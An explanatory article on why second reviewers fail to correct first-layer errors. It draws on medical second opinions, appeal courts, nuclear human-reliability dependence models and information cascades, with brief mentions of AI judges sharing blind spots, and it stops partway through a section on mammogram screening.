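# Why second-layer reviewers miss errors the first layer introduced

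## What a second review is meant to catch

In a second review, one person or system examines a judgment that another has already made. Appeal judges review the decisions of trial judges, radiologists reread one another's scans, programmers approve each other's code, and companies now use one AI model to grade the output, or the grades, of another. Institutions pay for this because they expect the second reviewer to catch a good share of the first one's mistakes. The second reviewer often lets those mistakes stand, for more than one reason.

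A malpractice claim from the United States illustrates this. In September 1991 a pathologist examined a mole from a 37-year-old woman and diagnosed malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Three colleagues in the same practice concurred, and their names went on the report. For about four and a half years the woman was convinced that she would die of it. After she changed insurers, her new doctors went back to the original specimen, and two outside experts called it an atypical Spitz nevus, an unusual mole that looks much like melanoma under the microscope. *Melanoma claims* (Ring and Tan, 2002) presents the diagnosis as a close call. Even the patient's own expert thought it was extremely close, and a mediation panel sided with the pathologist. Ring and Tan warn that they may have changed some facts to protect confidentiality, and they do not record whether the three colleagues knew the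 first diagnosis when they examined the slide.

In a simplified case, a mole is benign, but the first pathologist writes "melanoma". A colleague reads that report, looks at the slide and agrees.

In this example, the first pathologist is the *first layer*, the person or system that gives the first judgment, and the colleague is the *second layer*, which reviews that judgment. A layer's *verdict* is the judgment it hands on, which here is a diagnosis and elsewhere might be a ruling, an approval, a score or a label. An *introduced error* is a mistake in the first layer's verdict. The pathologist found a flaw that was not there, but passing a real melanoma as harmless would also count, as would getting a fact wrong, such as the thickness of a tumour that really is malignant. The *miss rate* is the share of introduced errors that the second layer does not correct. If the first layer gets 50 cases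 wrong and the second layer corrects 20 of them, the miss rate is 60 per cent.

The colleague knew the first verdict, which makes this a *visible-verdict review*. If the colleague had received the slide and the patient's details without the diagnosis, it would have been a *blind review*. A blind review withholds only the verdict, so the reviewer can still have all the evidence. Real practice sometimes falls in between. Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022) surveyed skin pathologists for *Histopathological Diagnosis of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, and most said that as consultants they look at the slides first, then read the earlier opinion before settling on their own.

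### Checking work and checking a checker

People use the word "check" for quite different jobs. A nurse who checks a dose compares someone else's work with a standard independent of them both, the doctor's order. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, describes a sound version. A pharmacist recalculates a chemotherapy dose, fills the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order and compares the result with the syringe. In the unsound version, someone holds up a syringe and a vial and asks a colleague, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague knows the expected answer before looking.

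Even drug checking involves separate mental tasks. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, distinguish comparing two pieces of information (the label and the prescription), generating a new one (a dose, a pill count), and judging plausibility, where a nurse uses professional knowledge to see that a prescription makes no sense for this patient. A calculation is easy to check independently, since the second person can count the pills before seeing the first count, but a comparison can never be fully independent because the checker has to read both pieces of information. For plausibility reviews, Pfeiffer and colleagues think independence hardly matters, and that quiet and time to think matter more.

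That last claim is harder to accept when the second person is reviewing another checker's work. In breast screening, the first check is a radiologist reading a mammogram and deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests. A second radiologist then answers the same question from the same images. There is no doctor's order to compare them against, so the nearest thing to a standard is the first radiologist's decision, which the second is supposed to be testing. That decision has some influence. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared second readers who knew the first reader's decision with second readers who did not. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screen, the estimated chance that the second would too was 74.7 per cent for those who knew and 69.8 per cent for those who did not. When the first reader had not recalled her, knowing made no visible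 difference. These figures don't show which group was right more often, but they suggest that independence matters when the job is to judge and the reviewer can see the earlier judgment.

The distinction depends on a reviewer's role, not their job title. A nurse who rechecks a syringe that another nurse has already approved is also a second-layer reviewer.

### Why agreement does not measure misses

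How often a second layer agrees with the first is the easiest thing to measure about it. Courts publish this as the *affirmance rate*, the share of appeals in which the higher court upholds the lower court's decision. The share of errors that the second layer misses is much harder to measure, because someone has to know which of the first verdicts were wrong, and the institution relies on the review to find that out.

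Two hypothetical appeal courts show how much the numbers can differ. Each hears 1,000 appeals and affirms 900. For simplicity, neither ever overturns a sound verdict.

| | Northern court | Southern court |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong trial verdicts among them | 125 | 400 |
| Wrong verdicts that the court reverses | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts that the court lets stand | 25 | 300 |
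| Affirmance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 75% |

The northern court reviews careful trial judges and catches most of their errors, while the southern court reviews poor ones and misses three errors in four. About 3 per cent of the appeals that fail in the north should have succeeded, compared with one in three in the south, yet the two courts' annual statistics would look the same.

A little algebra shows why. Let *e* be the share of first verdicts that are wrong, *m* the miss rate, and *f* the share of sound verdicts that the second layer overturns by mistake. Then

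affirmance rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e* × *m*

The first term is the share of verdicts that are sound and survive review, and the second is the share that are wrong and survive. A published affirmance rate gives the left-hand side and leaves three unknowns on the right. Suppose a court ignored the briefs and drew lots, affirming nine times in ten. Then *m* would be 0.9 and *f* would be 0.1, and the affirmance rate would be 90 per cent however good or bad the trial judges were.

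*A Study of Appellate Reversals* (Newman, 1992) describes a workshop where a trial judge argued that a reversal rate of about 14 per cent proved that somebody was doing the job badly. Jon Newman, a federal appeals judge who had earlier spent nearly eight years as a trial judge, replied that the rate was no measure of the quality of either court's work. A high rate might well be the trial judges' fault and a low one the appeal judges', and he would have to know what kinds of cases they were to say more. When he went through two years of his own court's decisions, he found a reversal rate about twice the official one, partly because he counted opinions while the official statisticians counted cases. The agreement rate therefore also depends on how decisions are counted.

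Radiology has the same problem. In RADPEER, an American College of Radiology programme, a second physician rereads a random sample of examinations without blinding, and *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* puts the usual discrepancy rate below 10 per cent. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* includes three papers on CT scans of injured patients, in which readings were discordant in 26 to 37 per cent of cases. The RADPEER rate may be lower because reviewers go along with the first reading. But trauma scans are also hard to read, and research teams may count small differences that a colleague would let pass, so the two percentages alone can't show whether deference explains the gap.

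Reviewers can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several AI judges, models that score or label the output of others, with human ratings. On criteria with graded levels, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the humans, so anyone who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have overrated them all.

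### How researchers get at the miss rate

A better study needs cases where the truth is known, or errors that the researchers planted. Without either, it can at least randomize which reviewers see the first verdict.

In *Judging Innocence* (2008), Garrett studied the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction, and traced how courts had handled their cases before then. Leaving death-penalty cases aside, courts had reversed 9 per cent of these convictions, against 10 per cent in a comparison group matched for charge, state and period. In this sample, then, innocence did not visibly improve a person's chances of reversal. The remaining 91 per cent can't be taken as the appeal judges' miss rate, because many of the exonerees never challenged the faulty evidence on appeal, so the judges often had no occasion to rule on it. The sample also leans towards failed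 appeals, since people whom an appeal had already freed for good had little reason to seek a DNA test.

Where no such test exists, diagnoses have to be judged against those of an expert panel. Kerr and colleagues did this with 100 skin biopsies that ranged from harmless moles to invasive melanoma. A single specialist matched the panel's diagnosis 65.3 per cent of the time. They then combined three readings of each case, taking the majority diagnosis, or the middle one if all three differed. Accuracy was practically the same whether the three readers worked blind (69.2 per cent) or saw the earlier diagnoses (69.9 per cent). But blind readers were unanimous in 49.9 per cent of cases, compared with 59.8 per cent for readers who saw the earlier diagnoses. When the combined diagnosis was wrong, all three readers had agreed on it 19.0 per cent of the time under blind reading and 29.9 per cent of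 the time when they saw the earlier diagnoses. A hospital that tracked only agreement would have chosen to show readers the earlier diagnoses, gained almost no accuracy, and had fewer dissents to warn it of errors.

The blind and visible readers in that comparison came from two separate studies, though their backgrounds were similar. The reference diagnosis is also somewhat uncertain. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that for rare ambiguous lesions, only years of follow-up, or possibly detailed genetic tests, could show who was right. Ring and Tan cite an earlier exercise in which eleven experts agreed on benign or malignant for only 30 per cent of 37 lesions. Some of the errors counted in a study like this may reflect real uncertainty about the diagnosis.

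Planted errors avoid that problem, because the researchers know exactly what is wrong. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised simulation trial of 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave doses with errors built in. Nurses on their own found 66.3 per cent of the errors, and pairs who checked separately found 77.7 per cent, so about a fifth of the errors got past both nurses. The second nurse's miss rate is a different figure, because it counts only the errors that the first nurse let through. Studies of this kind also cover only the errors that somebody thought to plant.

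Randomly assigning which reviewers see the first verdict isolates how much seeing it changes their judgments. Determining whether those changes are errors also requires knowing the correct answers. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), a trial of 149 dermatopathologists, had both random assignment and known correct answers, and found that earlier diagnoses led some readers to change from correct answers to incorrect ones.

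### Six ways for an error to survive

The known causes fall under six headings.

*Anchoring* is the influence of an earlier value or verdict on a later judgment, beyond what its worth as evidence justifies. In the classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people estimated what percentage of UN members were African after a wheel of fortune had stopped at a number. Their estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts this experiment before testing AI judges for the same weakness.

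*Deference* means letting a verdict stand because of who gave it, or because a rule requires it, even when the reviewer would have judged differently. Some deference is calculated, as when a reviewer thinks that the first judge was better placed to know or that disputing the verdict isn't worth the trouble.

*Incomplete records* leave the reviewer without the evidence that would expose the error. In another of the claims that Ring and Tan describe, a pathologist twice called a growth on a woman's chest benign, unaware that a different laboratory had reported on an earlier lesion there. After learning of that report and of a large mass in her armpit, the pathologist ordered another stain and changed the diagnosis to melanoma. The earlier report had not named melanoma either, but it pointed to pigment cells, so even a mistaken first diagnosis can help a later reviewer.

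*Reduced effort* means people work less hard because they know somebody else has checked or will check. *Steered attention* affects where they look. A report directs the reviewer to some features and away from others, or people stop searching once the first thing they see looks right, as ISMP notes of drug checks.

*Shared blind spots* are kinds of error that both layers miss, even when neither knows the other's verdict, because they have the same training, tools or materials. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an AI judge that marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same answer itself.

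All six causes can be present in one case. The colleague who confirmed the benign mole as melanoma may have started from the diagnosis on the report, respected the person who wrote it, lacked the patient's history, given the slide half a minute, looked mainly at the area the report described, and learned the same criteria from the same textbook. The signed report wouldn't show which of these caused the error, yet the remedies differ. Covering up the first diagnosis stops the reviewer from starting with it and removes most of its influence on where they look, but it does nothing about a missing history or a shared textbook. ISMP makes a similar point about medicines. A second person working separately will probably catch an arithmetic slip, since two people rarely make the same one. But a confusing vial label can mislead both people, so the pharmacy needs a better label.

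## The arithmetic of checks that depend on each other

Suppose a first layer handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong, and a second layer then reviews all 1,000. The number of errors left over is the number the first layer made, multiplied by the second layer's miss rate. In the symbols of the appeal-court formula, with *N* for the number of cases,

surviving errors = *N* × *e* × *m*

The multiplication is simple, but errors come from the value people use for *m*, which counts only cases where the first layer has already failed. Institutions usually know, at most, how often a reviewer misses errors when working alone, a rate called *p* here. A manager whose reviewer misses one error in five when working alone will expect 20 of the 100 errors to survive. This holds only if the two layers fail independently, meaning that a mistake by the first layer doesn't change the chance of one by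 the second. *Dependence* is any link that makes the second layer more likely to fail where the first has failed, and it raises *m* above *p*.

The second layer also makes its own mistakes. If it wrongly overturned 2 per cent of the 900 correct verdicts, it would add 18 new errors to the ones it missed.

### From independence to copying

Nuclear engineers needed numbers for this problem early because power plants rely on people to catch each other's errors. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) consider Person A, who does a task, and Person B, who checks it. They write that the best approach is to collect data on how often B fails when A has failed. Such data rarely exist, so they offered five levels of dependence, each with its own equation, as a fallback. Their 1980 text was a draft for comment. Yang and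 Park (2026) reprint the equations from the final 1983 edition in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (THERP is the handbook's method).

| Dependence | Miss rate *m* | Survivors of 100 errors if *p* = 0.2 | Survivors of 100 errors if *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *p* | 20 | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 24 | 7 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 31 | 16 |
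| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 60 | 51 |
| Complete | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Yang and Park give a general form for all five levels of dependence that amounts to *m* = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *p*. Here *m* is the share of the first layer's errors that the checker misses, *p* is the share the checker would miss working independently, and *d* is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The checker can be pictured as copying the first verdict in a share *d* of the cases and working independently in the rest. At high dependence (*d* = 1/2), the checker copies the first verdict on 50 of the 100 errors and misses a fifth of the other 50, for a total of 60 missed.

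The last column is more worrying. If a plant replaces its checker with one ten times better, the surviving errors fall from 20 to 2 when the checks are independent, but only from 60 to 51 when dependence is high, because most of the misses then come from copying.

Analysts have to choose the level of dependence themselves. Swain and Guttmann say that dependence rises as two actions get closer in time and space, and as two people become more alike in status, training and responsibility. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should choose the higher one. Swain and Guttmann consider full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual" and complete dependence unlikely.

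They illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. A client who gives a tax firm a wrong but believable record of expenses creates complete dependence, since the firm has nothing to check it against. If someone does the return at home and adds up a column again in the same direction, the second attempt depends heavily on the first. Adding in the opposite direction lowers the dependence, though the person may still misread the same badly written 3 as an 8. Waiting a day makes the second attempt at the arithmetic practically independent of the first, but the person will probably interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way again, for the same reasons. So the same pair of checks can be independent for one kind of error and almost completely dependent for another, and a single miss rate for the whole process averages over both.

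Ignoring dependence can make an estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand. In another of the handbook's examples, a technician uses one set of test equipment to calibrate three instruments. If the technician had a 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, independently, all three would be wrong once in a million times. But a mistake in setting up the test equipment affects all three. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of that mistake at 1 per cent. They also guessed that nine times in ten the technician would become suspicious when a second instrument needed adjusting, and would recheck the setup. That leaves one chance in a thousand that all three end up wrong. They didn't use their own equations here because they trusted their direct estimate more.

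The equations also rest on expert judgment, as Swain and Guttmann acknowledged. They tried spacing the middle levels at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way from independence to complete dependence, but rejected this because the jump from none to low was much too large. A logarithmic scale gave joint failure rates that they thought were unrealistically small. They settled on 5, 15 and 50 per cent as "interim values" because these gave believable answers, and they asked analysts to use real data wherever it existed. According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for the values, and analysts have kept using them unchanged for more than four decades. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed another model, which starts from how a first failure changes the context of later actions.

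Yang and Park made a first attempt at measuring *d*. They used records of student operators starting up a reactor on a simplified simulator to see how often a student who failed one action also failed a later one. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ran from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent, all above the handbook's low and moderate levels. A cautious analyst might not rely on these estimates, because each rests on one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students, and every pair in the list had at least one joint failure, which biases the results upwards. The estimates also describe successive actions by one person, and a second person's actions may depend more or less strongly on the first person's.

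The trial with planted drug errors allows a rough estimate for two people. Nurses working alone missed 33.7 per cent of the errors. If two such nurses checked independently, both would miss 11.4 per cent (0.337 × 0.337), but the pairs missed 22.3 per cent. If the first nurse in each pair did as well as a nurse alone, the second missed about 66 per cent of the errors the first missed. That makes *d* about 0.49, almost exactly the handbook's value for high dependence. One match doesn't show that the equation is right. Some of the dependence may also arise only because certain errors are hard for any nurse to spot, which is the idea behind the beta-binomial model of juries.

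### A sensible reviewer who corrects nothing

Some dependence between checks comes from poor procedure. Watson and Sides (2018), consultants who reviewed checking at a British nuclear licensee, write in *Check Mate* that industry trusts two-person checks despite a lack of evidence that they work. One cause of failure they list is that the first person passes on information that gives the second a false expectation. But even a careful, unbiased second reviewer who is good at statistics can let every error through.

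Suppose the first reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. Each case has two possible answers, equally likely before anyone looks, and the reviewers work from separate evidence, so that their errors are independent. If both judged on their own evidence alone, 100 cases would fall out like this:

| | First reviewer right | First reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer right | 72 | 8 |
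| Second reviewer wrong | 18 | 2 |

If the second reviewer sees the first verdict before she gives hers, she affirms it when her evidence agrees. When her evidence disagrees, she knows that the first reviewer is right in 18 of the 26 such cases and she is right in only 8, so she affirms the verdict anyway. She therefore affirms all 100 verdicts, and all 10 errors survive. Her *p* is 0.2 and her *m* is 1, which is complete dependence.

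Her decision to defer is correct given what she knows. If she had followed her own evidence in all 26 disagreements, she would have corrected 8 errors and introduced 18. But her deference harms people who rely on the pair and take the two signatures for independent opinions. They will calculate that both reviewers are right in 72 cases and both wrong in 2, and so expect an agreed verdict to be correct 97 per cent of the time. The true figure is 90 per cent, the same as the first reviewer would have achieved alone.

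Under blind review the two would disagree in 26 cases, including 8 of the 10 errors. The first reviewer would be right in the other 18, so someone has to settle each dispute. If a third reviewer, also right 80 per cent of the time on separate evidence, decided the disputed cases, the number of wrong verdicts would fall from 10 to about 7. Of these, 2 are errors that both of the others made, 1.6 are errors that the third reviewer fails to correct, and 3.6 are correct verdicts that she helps to overturn. An arbiter with better evidence could reduce the number further, but would still need the disagreements to show which cases to review.

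The order of the two reviewers also matters. If the weaker one goes first, the stronger one will follow her own evidence whatever the first verdict was, because the 9 to 4 odds now favour her. The final verdicts are still right 90 per cent of the time, but the file contains two independent opinions and 26 visible disagreements. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on how people learn from one another's choices, notes that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, and that some courts, including the US Navy's, still use a similar order.

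The second reviewer is useless only because her evidence is equally strong in every case. In practice the strength of evidence varies, and she should overrule the first verdict whenever her evidence alone would make her more than 90 per cent sure that it is wrong. Suppose she is 95 per cent reliable in a fifth of cases and about 76 per cent reliable in the others, which still averages 80. She will then overrule the first verdict when she disagrees with it in the 95 per cent cases, and defer to it in the rest. For every 10 errors, she corrects 1.9 and introduces 0.9 new ones, which is a small net gain, but she still misses 81 per cent of the original errors.

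### Chains of reviewers

Adding reviewers helps surprisingly little if each one sees the earlier verdicts. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked this out in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and one of their first examples is journal review. A referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it, and a third referee who knows of two rejections should lean further. An *information cascade* begins when a person does best to follow the earlier verdicts whatever their own evidence shows.

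In this model, reviewers judge a case one after another. The two possible verdicts are equally likely at the start, and each reviewer's own evidence points to the right one 70 per cent of the time. The first reviewer has no other information and follows that evidence. The second can infer from the first verdict what the first reviewer's evidence was. If her own evidence agrees, she gives the same verdict. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and she tosses a coin.

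When the first two verdicts agree, the third reviewer knows that the first reviewer's evidence supported that verdict and that the second's probably did too. Their combined evidence outweighs his own, so he gives the same verdict whichever way his evidence points. His verdict therefore gives the fourth reviewer no new information, and she and everyone after her are in the same position he was.

The chance that the chain ends up wrong depends on the first two verdicts:

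- Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595.
- Both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195.
- They differ with probability 0.21.

The factors of one half represent the coin tosses. When the two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and the third reviewer decides as if first in line. The chain therefore continues in pairs until a pair agrees. The chance that this pair is wrong is 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or 24.7 per cent, so about one chain in four settles permanently on the wrong verdict. A single reviewer would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so even an endless chain lowers the error rate by only about five percentage points.

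If eleven such reviewers judged blind and then voted, the majority would be wrong only when six or more of them erred, about 8 per cent of the time. With three blind reviewers, the majority would be wrong 21.6 per cent of the time, which is still better than a chain of any length. Cascades also start early in a chain, since the chance that ten reviewers go by without starting one is about 1 in 2,400.

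A long row of signatures is therefore misleading. If eleven independent reviewers of this quality all agreed, the odds that they were right would be more than 11,000 to 1. If eleven reviewers in a chain all agree, the odds are about 3 to 1, because the last nine verdicts add no evidence.

A slightly better first reviewer can make the final verdict less accurate. If the first reviewer's evidence is right 71 per cent of the time and the others' 70, the second defers to the first instead of tossing a coin when their evidence conflicts. Everyone after that also follows the first, so the chain is wrong 29 per cent of the time instead of 25. A stubborn second reviewer can make the final verdict more accurate. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider one who overrates her own evidence and follows it where others would toss a coin. When each reviewer's evidence is right 70 per cent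 of the time, this lowers the share of chains that end up wrong from 24.7 to 19.4 per cent, and her own verdicts are as accurate as before.

### What the cascade result depends on

The result depends heavily on reviewers seeing each other's verdicts without the evidence behind them. If they also shared the evidence, it would accumulate, and enough contrary findings would eventually overturn a wrong verdict. In the 2021 review's comparison of the two arrangements, a chain that shares only verdicts achieves less than half of the improvement that shared evidence would eventually bring, however accurate the individual reviewers are. With reviewers who are right 70 per cent of the time, it achieves about 18 per cent of that improvement.

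The verdicts in the model are also coarse. A reviewer who must write "benign" or "malignant" gives the same answer whether the evidence was strong or only slightly favored it, and chains of AI reviewers that pass on only labels have the same limitation. If reviewers instead reported a finely graded probability, a small change in one person's evidence would usually change the number slightly, and later reviewers could infer something from it. However, wrong cascades can still form on a fine scale. In a model that Abhijit Banerjee published in 1992, people choose any number between 0 and 1, but only the exact right one earns anything, so someone who thinks an earlier choice may be exactly right does better to copy it than to adjust it slightly.

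Cascades are easy to break, at least in theory. A run of a hundred matching verdicts may contain no more evidence than the first two. If a laboratory releases a contrary test result about as reliable as one reviewer's evidence, the next reviewer has reason to consult her own evidence again. The 1992 article makes the same point about smoking, arguing that new health findings could change behaviour even though millions of people already smoke.

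The comparison with eleven blind reviewers assumes that each brings separate evidence, but eleven pathologists who look at the same slide may all misread the same feature. Their majority would then be wrong more than 8 per cent of the time. Shared misreadings would also affect the chain, so the gap between the two arrangements could be wider or narrower than in the model.

Experiments show that people sometimes copy others' mistakes. The 2021 review cites Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. It also cites Zhang (2010), in which patients waiting for a transplant turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. Neither study gives a miss rate for professional reviewers, who may trust their own judgment more or less than the model's reviewers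 do.

The skin-biopsy comparison by Kerr and colleagues only partly fits the model. Readers who saw the earlier diagnoses agreed more often, as expected, but their combined diagnoses were no less accurate. With only three readers, though, the model doesn't predict a large loss of accuracy. For reviewers who are right 65 per cent of the time, it predicts that a blind majority will be right about 72 per cent of the time and a chain of three about 68 per cent. Comparing two separate studies with slightly different readers could easily hide that gap.

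## How a known first verdict shifts medical and forensic second opinions

A reviewer who defers to the first verdict because it is probably right knows she is deferring and can explain why. Anchoring can move her judgment towards that verdict without any decision to defer. A pathologist may believe she has judged a slide entirely for herself, yet reach a diagnosis closer to the one on the form than she would have if she hadn't seen it.

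Psychologists have two main explanations for this. Tversky and Kahneman, who ran the wheel-of-fortune experiment, proposed in 1974 that people start from the value in front of them, adjust it in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. Suppose a pathologist grades moles from 1 (harmless) to 5 (invasive melanoma) and would give a certain mole a 2 if she worked alone. If she is told that a colleague gave it a 4, she starts there, decides that 4 is too severe, and stops at 3 because she could defend that grade.

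The other explanation is selective search. The earlier verdict gives the reviewer something to look for, so she notices the features that fit it and overlooks those that don't. Her conclusion may follow validly from a biased sample of the evidence.

A reviewer who knows a colleague's diagnosis may adjust too little from it, or may search selectively for evidence that supports it. In the first case, her notes could be accurate and support a different diagnosis from the one she gave. In the second, the notes themselves would support the colleague's diagnosis, and someone who read them later would find nothing wrong. Studies that record only the final diagnosis can't distinguish between these explanations.

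### Why the rate of changed diagnoses is not enough

Hospitals can easily count how often a second opinion changes a diagnosis. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which a specialist breast tumour board changed the diagnosis for 43 per cent of 70 patients, and another in which second opinions on prostate samples disagreed with the first more often than not. These figures seem to show that second reviewers are quite willing to contradict the first.

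The rates at which reviewers change diagnoses don't show how often the same reviewers would have disagreed if they had not known the first diagnosis. A board that changes 43 per cent of diagnoses might have changed 60 per cent, or the same 43 per cent, if it had worked blind. Patients who reach a specialist centre may also have conditions that are unusually difficult to diagnose, which would raise the rate of disagreement whether or not reviewers knew the first diagnosis.

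Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* cites an earlier study in which 187 general pathologists in ten American states diagnosed the same moles and melanomas twice. They agreed with their own first reading 67 per cent of the time and with one another 55 per cent of the time. If a third of diagnoses change on a second look without outside influence, a researcher who shows pathologists an earlier diagnosis and sees some of them change their minds can't tell how much effect it had without knowing how many would have changed anyway.

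### The same slides, a year later

*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, a trial by Joann Elmore of the University of California, Los Angeles, and her colleagues, compared readings made with and without an earlier diagnosis. Earlier diagnoses led some readers away from correct answers. Each of the 149 dermatopathologists, who specialise in diagnosing skin disease under the microscope, first diagnosed 18 biopsies from a pool of 90 without any earlier opinion. At least twelve months later they received the same slides again. Nobody told them they had seen the slides before, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*. This time a random selection of the cases came with another specialist's diagnosis, and for the rest the researchers told the readers that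 no earlier diagnosis was available. The two rounds produced 5,322 readings.

The readers saw real diagnoses from colleagues, but the researchers selected only diagnoses that disagreed with the reader's own first answer. The scale had five classes, from benign to the more advanced invasive melanomas. A reader who had put a biopsy in class III might see a colleague's diagnosis from class II or class IV. The researchers randomized whether the diagnosis shown was more or less severe than the reader's own.

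Readers who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to change their first answer to a more severe one as readers who saw no diagnosis (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). Readers who saw a less severe diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to change theirs to a less severe one (1.19 to 1.59). Given these intervals, chance is unlikely to explain either result.

The number of readers who moved depends on the starting rate as well as the relative risk. If 20 in 100 would have moved up anyway, a relative risk of 1.52 means that about 30 in 100 did so after seeing a more severe diagnosis. Whatever the starting rate, roughly a third of the upward moves made after seeing a more severe diagnosis would not have happened without it. For downward moves after a less severe diagnosis, the share is a little over a quarter.

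An article on the medical news site MDedge, *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, gives separate figures for readers whose first answer matched the expert panel's diagnosis and for those whose first answer did not.

| Reader's first answer | Relative risk of moving up after seeing a more severe diagnosis | Relative risk of moving down after seeing a less severe diagnosis |
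|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.96 (1.31 to 2.93) | 1.37 (1.14 to 1.64) |
| Wrong | 1.46 (1.27 to 1.68) | 1.32 (1.07 to 1.64) |

The readers whose first diagnosis was correct are the most useful group for studying missed errors. The diagnosis they were shown had to differ from their own, so they always saw a colleague's wrong diagnosis of a case they had already got right. About half of the upward moves they made after seeing a more severe diagnosis would not have happened without it, and every one of those moves replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one. The intervals in the table overlap, so the trial can't establish that readers who had been right were easier to sway than readers who had been wrong.

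Elmore told MDedge that the stronger pull toward more severe diagnoses was understandable, because doctors worry about missing something. But an error in either direction can harm a patient. A doctor may cut out too much skin if the diagnosis is too severe, or leave a dangerous growth if it is too mild.

### Influence that readers did not notice

Before the trial, the researchers asked participants whether a first diagnosis influenced their second opinions. About 69 per cent said it somewhat influenced them, and 31 per cent said it did not influence them at all. MDedge reports that in the trial the two groups were almost equally likely to move towards a less severe diagnosis. For moves towards a more severe diagnosis, the relative risk was 1.29 among those who had denied any influence and 1.64 among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 46 participants had denied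 any influence, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size.

This result helps to distinguish anchoring from deliberate deference. Some of the shift toward the colleague's diagnosis in the trial was probably sensible, since a qualified colleague's diagnosis is evidence. But people who deliberately give weight to a colleague's view should know they are doing so. Those who said they gave it no weight but still shifted toward it were either anchoring or describing their habits inaccurately.

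The trial measures how much a first diagnosis sways readers, but not how much it should. Its design also makes the influence look more harmful than it would be in routine laboratory work, because readers who had been right never saw a correct diagnosis. In routine work, a reader who would get the case right alone will often see a correct first diagnosis, and being drawn towards it does no harm. A reader who would get it wrong may see a correct diagnosis and improve. The errors that first diagnoses cause can therefore be offset by the errors they correct, which may help explain why Kerr and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the trial, found almost the same accuracy with and without earlier diagnoses.

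The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, told the University of Washington that the effect may have been so large because these biopsies are very hard to diagnose, though she added that second opinions matter most in hard cases. The researchers also gave reasons they might have underestimated the effect. All the participants were experienced specialists, who may trust their own judgment more than most doctors do, and people tend to take more care when they know they are in a study. Some may also have kept notes from the first round, as AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) mentions, and relied on those instead of the diagnosis on the form.

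Agreement also made readers more confident. In the separate comparison of 100 biopsies, Kerr and colleagues asked readers to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Third readers who agreed with both earlier diagnoses rated themselves 0.56 points higher than those in cases with any disagreement. That is a large difference, since about 90 per cent of all ratings were 4, 5 or 6. Some of the difference is probably because easy cases produce both agreement and confidence. But one of the 100 biopsies was an invasive melanoma of the most serious class, and 7 of the 16 groups of three readers who saw each other's diagnoses settled on a less serious diagnosis. In two of those groups, all three readers agreed on class III, which covers severe abnormality and melanoma that has not yet invaded deeper tissue, and a doctor who received their matching reports would have had little reason to ask for a fourth.

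More than 60 per cent of the trial's participants said they preferred to have the original report when giving a second opinion. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told MDedge that first reports sometimes contain critical information and that doctors should decide case by case whether to read them. His objection applies to withholding the whole report. A laboratory could pass on the patient's history and test results but leave out the diagnosis, although some slide descriptions would reveal it.

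### Mammograms in alternate months

The skin trial took place under test conditions, and no patient's treatment depended on it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* identifies only one study that directly compared blind and visible second reading in a working breast screening programme. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) studied 87,487 mammograms taken in the south of the Netherlands between July 2009 and July 2011, each read by two radiologists. Each month, the programme switched between showing the second radiologist the first one's decision and withholding it. The programme referred a woman for further tests if either radiologist wanted to refer her. The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted the cancers that came to light after a clear screening result.

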